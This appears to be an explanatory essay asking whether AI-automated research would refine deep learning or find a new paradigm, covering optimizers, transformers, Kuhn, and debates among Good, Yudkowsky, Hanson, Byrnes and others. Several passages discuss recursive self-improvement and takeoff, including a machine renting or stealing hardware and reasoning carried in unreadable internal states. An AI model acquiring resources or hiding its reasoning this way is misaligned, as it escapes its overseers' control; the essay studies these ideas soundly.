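# Whether AI-Automated Research Would Refine Deep Learning or Discover a New Paradigm

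## What would count as a new paradigm in AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of designing and improving computer systems for tasks such as translating text, recognizing images or writing programs. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now do a growing share, proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results with little human direction. This is called automated research. The system that does it, a research agent, is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text) that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out a research task over many steps.

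These agents are neural networks trained by gradient descent, and so are nearly all the systems they try to improve. Automated research could keep improving such networks or replace them with a different kind of design. People's expectations depend partly on evidence about what the agents can do, and partly on how different they think a design must be to count as new.

### Training a neural network

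A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights determine the network's output. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote in a *Nature* review that a typical system had hundreds of millions of weights. Large language models have hundreds of billions.

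A training program sets a neural network's weights automatically. It feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one and computes a single number for the error. It then works out, for every weight, how much the error would grow if that weight alone rose by a tiny amount. The list of these values is the gradient. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, then repeats the process with new examples.

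A network with one weight, w, multiplies its input by w. If the input is 3, the right answer is 12 and w is 2, the output is 6. The error, measured as half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, is 18. The gradient is (6 − 12) × 3 = −18, so raising w lowers the error. Subtracting one hundredth of the gradient from w changes w to 2.18, the output to 6.54 and the error to about 14.9. Further steps bring w close to 4.

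In a network with many layers, a weight in an early layer affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, from the output layer backwards. In the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on the method, partly because they expected gradient descent to get stuck at weight settings where no small change would reduce the error. LeCun and colleagues wrote that this is rarely a problem in large networks.

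Their key point about deep learning is that the layers learn from data what to detect (edges first, then motifs, then parts of objects), without an engineer designing it. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, emphasize backpropagation, which they see as uniting the many methods called "neural". They add that the field's standard software is in effect machinery for computing gradients. Both features belong in a definition. The deep learning paradigm is the practice of building AI by training large neural networks on data with gradient descent, producing systems that store their knowledge in learned weights.

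### Three levels of change

A component change puts a new part into an existing design. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, is a recent case. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, and for about a decade the usual choice had been Adam or its variant AdamW, which work on each weight separately. Muon works on a whole matrix (a rectangular table) of weights at once. It keeps a running total of recent gradients, the momentum:

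Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + gradient at step t, with μ = 0.95

Any matrix M breaks down into a set of directions, each with a strength, in the form M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ the strengths. If M were used unchanged, a few strong directions would dominate the learning. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which has the same directions at equal strength, and subtracts a small multiple of the result from the weights. It uses five rounds of a polynomial formula, the Newton–Schulz iteration, to bring all the strengths near 1 without computing the exact breakdown.

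Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, because some weights became too large. To fix this, they added weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and rescaled the steps so that matrices of different shapes get steps of similar size. Muon then matched AdamW with about 52% of the processing power for training. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), which covers models of up to 72 billion weights, Muon equaled or beat AdamW and kept improving as the number of examples per step rose. According to *On MUON optimization* (2026), the top-scoring language models whose makers have disclosed the optimizer all use Muon, a variant of it or AdamW, and Muon is heavily overrepresented. Still, Muon doesn't change the network, the error measure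 or the gradients, and Jordan, in *Muon optimizer*, even recommends using AdamW for some of the weights.

An architecture change replaces the overall plan of the network and keeps the method of training. In the mid-2010s the standard network for translation was recurrent. It went through a sentence word by word and kept a running summary, the hidden state, which it recomputed at every word from the previous state and the new word. Step 50 had to wait for step 49, so the many parallel processors of a modern chip stood partly idle. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. In their network, the transformer, each position in the text produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares each query with all the keys, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and passes on the average of the values in those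 shares:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts scores into shares. The network does this calculation for all positions at the same time, and each position can use information from any other in a single step, however far apart they are. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. On a standard English–German test, the large transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, two points above the best earlier system, using less than a third of its training compute. Vaswani and colleagues nonetheless trained their network with Adam, an existing optimizer, and kept the two-part layout of earlier translation networks. Attention had also already been added to recurrent networks.

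A new paradigm drops a defining feature of the old one. The clearest case in AI is the move from hand-written symbolic programs to networks that learn. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognize bacterial infections and turned the answers into a diagnostic program of several hundred if-then rules, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. The program lacked anything the doctors could not put into words. Such expert systems stored their knowledge in statements that people wrote and could read, whereas a neural network stores it in weights learned during training.

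This change happened in stages. Researchers interested in learning held their first workshop in 1981, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dates the rise of programs that learn rules from curated examples to the late 1980s and the 1990s, but many of those programs still took input features that people had designed by hand. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), the shift to deep learning began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from December 2012.

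### Kuhn's paradigms and machine learning

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its present use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used it in several senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains the two that matter most. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, an admired solution that later researchers imitate, such as Newton's *Principia*. In the broad sense, it is everything a field shares: theories, instruments, techniques and values. Most research is what Kuhn called normal science, which solves puzzles within the accepted framework without testing the framework itself. In his account, a revolution follows a crisis of confidence and revises the framework. Some earlier achievements are lost, and the old and new frameworks are "incommensurable", meaning there is no common measure for comparing them.

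Much of the idea of a paradigm carries over to machine learning. Dotan and Milli (2019) observe in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that researchers commit to a "model-type", such as neural networks or decision trees. Researchers extend it to new problems, and when it fails they may blame a shortage of data or compute. The field also lost something when neural networks replaced expert systems, whose rules people could read.

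But Kuhn wrote about natural sciences, whose frameworks contain theories about the world. A model-type is not a theory, as Dotan and Milli point out, and it is hard to see how observation could refute one. Machine learning also seems to have the common measure that Kuhn said rival paradigms lack. Rival methods compete on shared, scored tests called benchmarks, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best existing score as the main justification for a new method.

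That measure may not be neutral. The same work credits an early program of shared tests, run by the American defense research agency DARPA, with helping the field move from symbolic AI to machine learning. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that deep learning won in 2012, also shifted evaluation towards settings with plentiful data and compute, where deep learning does best. A benchmark can settle a dispute only among people who accept it. Research agents face the same problem, because they need a score to work towards and many of the available scores were developed alongside deep learning.

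### Where to draw the line

The transformer was a revolution in Kuhn's narrow sense, because it gave researchers a solution to imitate, which they carried from translation into vision, speech and protein structure prediction. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe it as a second wave of unification, after deep learning itself, which narrowed the field further to one type of network. It was a refinement in the broad sense, since researchers kept computing gradients on the same kinds of chips and competing on the same benchmarks.

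An important invention is not necessarily a new paradigm. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, graded the contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun by how non-obvious they were. It gave the top grade, "breakthrough", to Muon, which is still a component change.

A research agent might design a network that beats the transformer as clearly as the transformer beat recurrent networks, and train it by gradient descent. People who count the transformer as a new paradigm would call this network another, while people who reserve the term for methods that abandon gradient training or learned weights would call it a refinement of deep learning. The two groups could agree on all the facts and differ only in how they use the term. The stricter usage suits the question better because anyone can apply it by inspecting the design, without waiting to see how the field reacts. But some inventions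 that transform the industry will count as refinements under this usage.

Under this definition, some ventures that present themselves as alternatives to today's language models would not count as new paradigms. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised over $1 billion, according to Transformer. LeCun is pursuing world models, which predict how a situation will develop, and Silver is pursuing reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Both would still train neural networks. Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs is closer to a new paradigm because it wants to join language models to explicit symbolic reasoning.

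| Design | Does gradient descent set the weights? | Do learned weights hold the knowledge? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon in place of AdamW | Yes | Yes | Component change |
| Transformer in place of recurrent networks | Yes | Yes | Architecture change |
| World models built as neural networks | Yes | Yes | Architecture change |
| Neural networks that learn by trial and error alone | Yes | Yes | Refinement |
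| Networks in which each weight changes only with activity at its own two ends | No | Yes | Paradigm change |
| Language model joined to explicit concepts and rules | In part | In part | Paradigm change if the explicit part holds much of the knowledge |

### The loop of automated research

Research agents repeatedly propose an idea, implement it, test it and interpret the results. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) summarizes one of the simplest examples, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which the agent proposes a change to a piece of code, trains a model briefly and keeps the change only if the score improves. The AI Scientist, a more elaborate system, also writes a paper and reviews it automatically, for about $15 per paper according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026).

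Most disputes about originality concern the first step, proposing. They include whether machines have ever produced new concepts, how original current agents are, whether training on published papers confines them, and what neural architecture search can achieve. Neural architecture search is an older technique that looks for the best-scoring network within a defined set of designs, its search space, and cannot propose anything outside that set. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) explains that the AI Scientist discards ideas that are too similar to existing literature. An idea can pass that filter and still be a small variation.

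Hardware and software matter at the implementation step, because today's chips and libraries suit gradient training and an unusual design may need tools that do not exist. The dispute over compute mainly concerns testing, because some methods are scale-dependent innovations. Their advantage grows with compute, so a short trial using little compute understates their value.

Agents can do more than read off a score when they interpret results. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), the agent writes down a numerical prediction before each experiment and then reconciles the outcome with it, so that it can learn from failures. Whether ordinary research eventually exposes the limits of a paradigm depends on this kind of interpretation. Interpretation is also the stage at which people would have to make sense of a successor system designed largely by other AI systems.

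The last step, repeating, requires choosing what to try next. This takes research taste, the skill of picking questions and experiments worth pursuing. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent compares each result with the best design so far, which makes the search greedy, meaning that it favors changes that improve results immediately. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* reports that loops without outside direction tend to settle on local refinements of the current best design. Both findings suggest that automated research would refine deep learning, but they concern the way people have set up these loops, and a different rule for keeping results could change them. This step also raises quantitative disputes about what many agents could find in parallel, how much automation a change of paradigm needs, and how forecasting models treat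 recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved ones are better at making the next improvement.

Some people expect automated researchers to design successors that today's engineers would not recognize. Others expect refinement first, and a new paradigm only once the agents have become much more capable. Still others think deep learning, with enough refinement, will never need replacing. Transformer reports that Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research thinks it will be too hard for language models to "go outside" the current paradigm any time soon. LeCun, Silver and Cao are already looking for an alternative themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that AI of general human ability still requires "one or two big ideas".

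## The case that self-improving AI would build unrecognizable successors

The idea that machines would design other machines on principles of their own is older than deep learning. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave an argument for this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, he reasoned, it could design better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

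Good also expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that AI's development has since supported. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was admitting that he didn't know, and the later machines might have neural circuitry too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, that a process able to make significant progress on other processes will either stall or take off when applied to itself. He thought it very unlikely that the result would resemble the pace of human progress. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) examined the evidence at length. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described the speed of improvement as the skilled effort going into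 a system ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). He also expected most AI systems to have an internal organization quite unlike a human mind's.

Put together, their remarks give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The space of possible designs for an intelligent system is enormous.
2. Evolution and human designers have reached only a small part of it, and accidents of history largely explain which part.
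3. A system that can redesign its own algorithms does not have to stay in that part.
4. Each redesign makes the system better at redesigning, so the next change is larger.
5. After several rounds, therefore, little of the original design remains.

These writers focused mostly on how quickly a machine would gain ability and said much less about how its design would change, and none of them set the argument out as a list.

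### How much of the space is worth reaching

Both sides agree that there are many possible designs, but that alone doesn't favor either side. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but almost all of them do nothing useful. Yudkowsky himself lists the vastness of search spaces among the reasons someone might expect self-improvement to fizzle out, since the easy improvements would run out quickly and the rest would be very hard to find.

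His evidence that known designs are far from the best comes mainly from the brain. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they play chess with a visual system that evolved for spotting predators. Natural selection also improves designs slowly. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. If it does spread, it takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000.

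This is good evidence that better designs than the brain are possible. It is weaker evidence about deep learning, because engineers can compare alternatives and throw away a bad plan, which natural selection cannot do. History also constrains engineers, since the chips and benchmarks they inherited suit some methods better than others. But Yudkowsky's case against the brain doesn't show how far today's neural networks are from the best design people could have chosen.

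### Getting there from here

A search process may never find a better design, even if one exists. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel. Wheels are highly efficient, and one turns inside ATP synthase, a molecule that cells use to make their fuel. Yet animals almost never have them. Natural selection keeps only changes that help immediately, and half a wheel doesn't help an animal. Engineers can make wheels because they can imagine the finished design and fix its problems before building it.

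Whether automated researchers would build unrecognizable successors depends largely on whether they search more like engineers or more like natural selection. Yudkowsky expected early AI systems to fall between the two, and only sufficiently advanced ones to go beyond human engineers. If he was right, the first automated researchers would be more confined to nearby designs than the people they replace. The simplest research loops of 2026 fit that description, since they keep a change only when the score improves.

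Neural networks are also harder to rewrite than the programs in Yudkowsky's scenario, because a language model's abilities are spread over billions of learned weights, which are much harder to edit deliberately than a programmer's code. A research agent can more easily rewrite the far shorter program that trains the next model, but each redesign then requires a training run. The further the new design departs from the current one, the more training it needs. A modest change may let the new model start from the old weights, while a radical one means learning everything again, from data or from the old model's outputs.

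A sufficiently capable automated researcher might still reason its way to a design far from deep learning, as people did with the wheel, and decide that the design justified retraining. But being able to redesign itself doesn't mean it can identify good designs, and the third premise requires both abilities.

### Whether gains would compound

Yudkowsky illustrated compounding with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. In such a pile, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asked what the corresponding number would be for intelligence if a system used each improvement to help make the next.

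He described three possibilities. With k below 1, returns shrink so fast that a thousandfold increase in effort might yield only a few more units of improvement, and progress levels off. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up growth in an economy that already grows by reinvesting. With k well above 1, a single system could pull far ahead of everyone else.

His evidence for the highest value comes from human evolution. If each advance in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later ones should have taken far longer, but the fossil record shows no such slowdown. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses around a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains would have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient. They grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made additional brain tissue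 more valuable.

But natural selection does not get better at designing animals as they become smarter, so Yudkowsky has to add that feedback himself. He imagines a mind improving itself along the same curve of difficulty, and concludes that it would either get stuck low on the curve or climb it faster and faster. Few such minds would make steady progress in between. This conclusion depends on the curve having roughly the same shape for computer-designed minds as for hominids. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, examined limits on computation that could restrict self-improvement.

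The systems built so far fall somewhere between the two extremes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the 2026 survey, finds that they can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later ones, but it does not find that this improvement reliably accelerates. Yudkowsky could answer that his prediction concerned minds working without outside help, whereas people still supply most of these systems with goals, tests and hardware. That answer is fair, but it also means the present evidence can't confirm his prediction.

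### Fast gains from a familiar design

Even if gains do compound, a system could become far more capable without becoming strange. Yudkowsky's scenarios include a machine that rents or steals much more hardware. He also considers an intelligence explosion that involves no redesign, in which someone merely runs the same design on vastly more computing power, much as a nuclear pile goes critical when workers add more of the same bricks.

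Human evolution, his main evidence for compounding, supports the same conclusion. Human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small adjustments. The brain's overall anatomy hardly changed over the period that led to language and science.

Yudkowsky attributes this to the way genes spread. If one gene is useful only in the presence of another, the other has to become common first, and genes that depend on both spread later still. Complex machinery therefore accumulates slowly however strong the selection for intelligence, and a few hundred thousand generations were not enough for a new kind of brain. The human case shows that a very large gain in ability can come with a small change in design, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the fourth premise. But it doesn't show that self-improving AI would keep its design, because an engineer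 could replace the core of a design in a single step.

The conclusion follows only if the largest available gains at each round lie outside the existing design, which could be true at some stages and false at others. Yudkowsky himself describes a rational system as one that invests where returns are highest. Such a system has little reason to start over with a new design while more hardware, better data and better optimizers still bring large returns.

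### Hanson's reply

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated these questions with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and to keep the results secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

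His real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood very early what computers could do, and his skilled group was working on the same loop as UberTool. But the group's tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the group broke up.

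Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few important ideas, so he didn't think Engelbart had merely missed some of the important ones. The small insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and Hanson expected the same of AI. He also pointed out that competitors differ more when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. Applied to AI designs, this would mean that a researcher with one great idea could get far ahead of the field only if intelligence depends on a few crucial choices.

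Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because better text editing didn't improve the brains that did the designing. He cared about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. The AI Alignment Forum's *Recursive self-improvement* argues more broadly that people have made enormous progress by passing on knowledge and infrastructure, but without rewriting the brain itself. It also lists other reasons Yudkowsky gave for sudden jumps, such as one improvement opening the way to the next and a stock of hardware that existing programs use poorly. Hanson wrote that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no greater cumulative advantage for AI systems than for human teams with tools.

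Yudkowsky identified a real difference between Engelbart's team and an AI that designs AI, but such an AI may still need the same thousands of insights and simply find them faster, perhaps by running many copies of itself in place of the community Hanson describes. Hanson's account still allows for strange designs, because many small changes can eventually add up to something unrecognizable, as they did between the first nervous systems and the human brain. His argument is stronger against a sudden leap by one project than against an eventual change of paradigm.

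Later events have favored Hanson on a related point, whether AI projects would converge on similar techniques. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought approaches to machine intelligence were so diverse that code from one was of little use to another, which made it somewhat more likely that one project would pull ahead. He acknowledged that Hanson expected successful techniques to reduce this diversity. They did, and the field now works mostly on neural networks, very often transformers. Projects that share a design can easily use each other's improvements, which speeds up refinement, while a project with an unusual design has to do much more of the work alone.

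### Byrnes and the brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, also expects a sudden change to a very different kind of AI, but his argument doesn't depend on AI repeatedly redesigning itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack, and that they make up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. He expects someone to eventually find the missing algorithm, and he thinks it will resemble the one the human brain uses.

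Byrnes guesses that a system of human ability and speed could be trained from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip. Once the new approach does anything impressive that language models can't, he expects it to need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He expects this to take at most about two years. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, puts the work needed to cross that gap at millions of person-years.

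Byrnes expects human researchers to make the discovery, probably while experimenting with small models and publishing their results openly. Some researchers already work on loosely brain-inspired designs. Yann LeCun's JEPA, as Transformer describes it, compresses data into an abstract state and predicts there, without trying to reproduce every word or pixel. Byrnes thinks language models will help with such work the way search engines and programming libraries do.

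He adds that he isn't sure he would care if they turned out to do it alone, because he is writing about the world after the discovery. His prediction of a sharp jump doesn't depend on automated research either. In Bostrom's terms, he expects recalcitrance to be low once people have the right approach, so ordinary effort would be enough. He thinks AI that does excellent AI research would arrive too late to matter much, because a system that good at research would already be good at nearly everything else.

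In Yudkowsky's scenario, a machine improves itself until it becomes something new, whereas in Byrnes's the new kind of machine comes first. Byrnes's view therefore supports the claim that another paradigm exists, but gives little support to the claim that automated research will find it. The successor he describes would also be less alien than the one Good declined to imagine. It might baffle engineers used to language models but not a neuroscientist. If its makers trained it as a neural network by gradient descent, it could even count as an architecture change. Byrnes still expects it to behave very differently, and argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that, without a conceptual breakthrough, it would pursue its goals with indifference to people.

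The weakest part of Byrnes's position is his comparison of language models with search engines. In Liron Shapira's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes said he had stopped predicting that language models would "plateau", and conceded that he would probably have been surprised by how much they could do. He still expected them to struggle in areas no person had explored. But in August 2026 a research version of the language model Claude made a significant advance on the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

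Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the primes from 1859, to show that people can fail for a long time to make an important discovery despite a large reward, so years of failure don't prove there is nothing to find. But if a language model can supply a new idea in the same field, it is harder to treat AI as a minor tool in the search. A new learning algorithm is a different kind of target, though, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, while an algorithm may look unpromising until someone has developed it.

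### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence that the missing algorithm exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. The instructions for building a brain must fit into a fairly small genome. People with essentially the same brain design went from living on the savannah to farming and building computers and rockets, without anyone redesigning their brains for each task.

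This shows that some physical system can learn to do all of these things, and that its starting design is small enough to fit in a genome. It is good evidence against the view that general intelligence requires a separate engineering project for every skill. It doesn't show that the design is easy to find, and Byrnes agrees that decades of work have failed to find it. It also doesn't rule out today's networks reaching the same abilities by another route, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

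Even if the algorithm exists, it might not arrive suddenly. Ryan Greenblatt, in the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*, argued that people would build weaker versions first, possibly combined with language models, and run them on large clusters well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He pointed out that a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of modern language models, yet developing them took many years of research. An early brain-like system might need a thousand times more compute than the brain, and closing that gap would take time.

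Byrnes replied that the weaker versions would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so the period of visible progress would still be short. He also doubted that adding parts of the brain's design to language models would be useful, because he thinks the cortex is the essential part and engineers already know about the others.

Another commenter argued that because natural selection proceeds by small steps, the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, which suggests a gradual path to it. The commenter allowed that one innovation might account for most of the value. A further reply compared the brain to a modern steam engine, which engineers developed through a long series of cruder working machines. Someone who copies such an engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Likewise, researchers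 who copy the brain won't necessarily follow the gradual path that evolution took.

The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so we can infer little from its appearance on Earth about how likely it was. Yudkowsky illustrates the consequences with an analogy. Many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, even if one was ten times harder than another. Similarly, a step that looks quick in the history of life may have been extremely improbable.

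He concludes that the change from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans was too recent and too short to be one of these hard steps. The origin of life or of multicellular organisms might be one. A step that was hard for evolution isn't necessarily hard for an engineer, as the wheel shows, but researchers can't infer how hard it is to invent a mind from the fact that evolution produced one.

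## The case that automated research would refine deep learning, at first or for good

An automated researcher could be very useful without finding the brain's algorithm or any other new paradigm. Deep learning is still improving, and a research agent can test many improvements with little compute by training a small model. Many people therefore expect automated research to refine deep learning, but they disagree about whether it would ever move beyond it.

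### Climbing a measure that deep learning already leads

A research agent that keeps only the changes that raise its score is hill climbing. Suppose the usual design scores 90 after ten years of tuning, while a completely different design scores 60 when first built but would reach 99 after the same amount of tuning. The agent compares 60 with 90 and drops the new design, and it will treat other new designs the same way. A faster agent with the same rule would only get through the improvements to the usual design sooner. Chips and software made for gradient training widen the gap between the usual design's score and a new design's first score.

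Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton come close to this argument in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), published on their site AI as Normal Technology. They think hill climbing can speed up narrow progress where success is easy to check, such as making existing systems more efficient, which companies already use agents to do. But they don't expect it to lead to broad recursive self-improvement. They and their colleagues also gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

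They also appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents do a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If automation makes half the work a hundred times faster, the whole job goes about twice as fast, and if it does the same for nine tenths of the work, the job goes about nine times as fast. If choosing new directions is part of the work that stays slow, refinement becomes faster relative to everything else, which gives companies a further reason to prefer it.

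Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence is about current models. They acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that they are known for taking one side of the debate, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. They also leave open whether recursive self-improvement needs open-ended research at all. The changes they expect soon are efficiency gains, which would mostly be component changes on the three-level scale.

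### Erdil's doubts about a software explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a reason why refinement might last longer. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which better AI systems use a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data so much more efficiently that each gain helps produce the next, and perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo above 50%.

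Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. When Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu earlier, they thought human-level AI was three decades away. The transcript, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, includes a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, in which farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed together and extra horsepower was only one part. If AI progress also depends on many things outside the laboratory, automated researchers can't quickly use up what deep learning has to offer, and they have less reason to look for a replacement.

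That last step goes beyond what Erdil argued. His argument was about speed, and a new paradigm in the 2030s would fit his dates. He has also underestimated AI before. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he acknowledged that in a November 2023 dialogue he had been too pessimistic about AI progress in mathematics.

So neither Erdil nor Kapoor and Narayanan claim that deep learning is permanent. That claim needs another premise, that refined deep learning will eventually do everything people want from AI. Demis Hassabis allows for this, as Transformer reports that he thinks existing techniques might reach general human ability "with some innovation". Deep learning also tends to absorb rival methods. Reinforcement learning seemed to have been displaced by the transformer, but it is now an important part of how companies train language models.

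### Symbolic AI had a head start too

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple network that adjusts the strength of its connections with experience. By 1971, according to Transformer, symbolic AI, which used hand-written rules, had beaten this approach. Symbolic AI led the field then as deep learning does now, but it later lost that lead. The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew the "Bitter Lesson" from such defeats, which is that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human thinking. A lead that depends on the hardware and data of its time can disappear when those change.

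This is a serious problem for the view that refinement will last for good, but much less of one for the view that it comes first. More than half a century passed between the perceptron and AlexNet, and some researchers kept working on neural networks during that time even though most of the field had given up on them. A hill-climbing agent in 1975 would probably have worked on improving expert systems. For a similar shift to happen again, somebody would have to let some agents pursue designs with poor scores for a long time, or people would have to do that work themselves.

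Steven Byrnes, who expects a sudden change to brain-like AI, considers a related objection in *Foom and Doom 1*, that someone would already have found a much more powerful paradigm if one existed. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in highly profitable technologies, but he gives examples, including putting wheels on suitcases. If he is also right that the brain-like approach would need little further research, ten years of tuning would keep deep learning ahead only until someone found that approach.

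### Refinement first, replacement later

Many people who expect a new paradigm also expect refinement to come first. They think ordinary improvements will make AI systems better at research until the systems can find a new paradigm themselves. Adam Marblestone, who doubts this will happen soon, gave an example to the publication Transformer. Today's language models stop learning when their training ends, and he said that making them larger may never fix that, but that a large enough model "might invent a way" to fix it "because it's a researcher". The LessWrong post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* is more optimistic and puts the chance that transformers find a better architecture by 2030 at 50%.

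The most detailed version is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-0 to Agent-5. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster than normal. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the normal pace. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at building experiments, but three quarters of OpenBrain's scientists have better research taste, which in the scenario includes having "inklings of potential new paradigms".

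Two months later, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help produce two breakthroughs. The first changes how models think. A language model reasons by writing text and reading it back, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, while the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. OpenBrain feeds that state back into the network's early layers, which could carry over 1,000 times as much information. The scenario calls this "neuralese recurrence". It restores something like the recurrence that the transformer removed, including the step-by-step processing that slows training. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the slower training was probably why the leading companies hadn't adopted it, and expected the tradeoff to look much better by April 2027.

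The second breakthrough, iterated distillation and amplification, changes how models learn. OpenBrain gives a model extra time, tools and copies of itself so that it produces better answers. OpenBrain then trains a new model to reach those answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model.

Neither idea is new. The scenario cites a 2024 Meta paper for the first and notes that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, learned in the second way. OpenBrain's automated researchers succeed at this stage by making known ideas work on a large scale, so both results are refinements.

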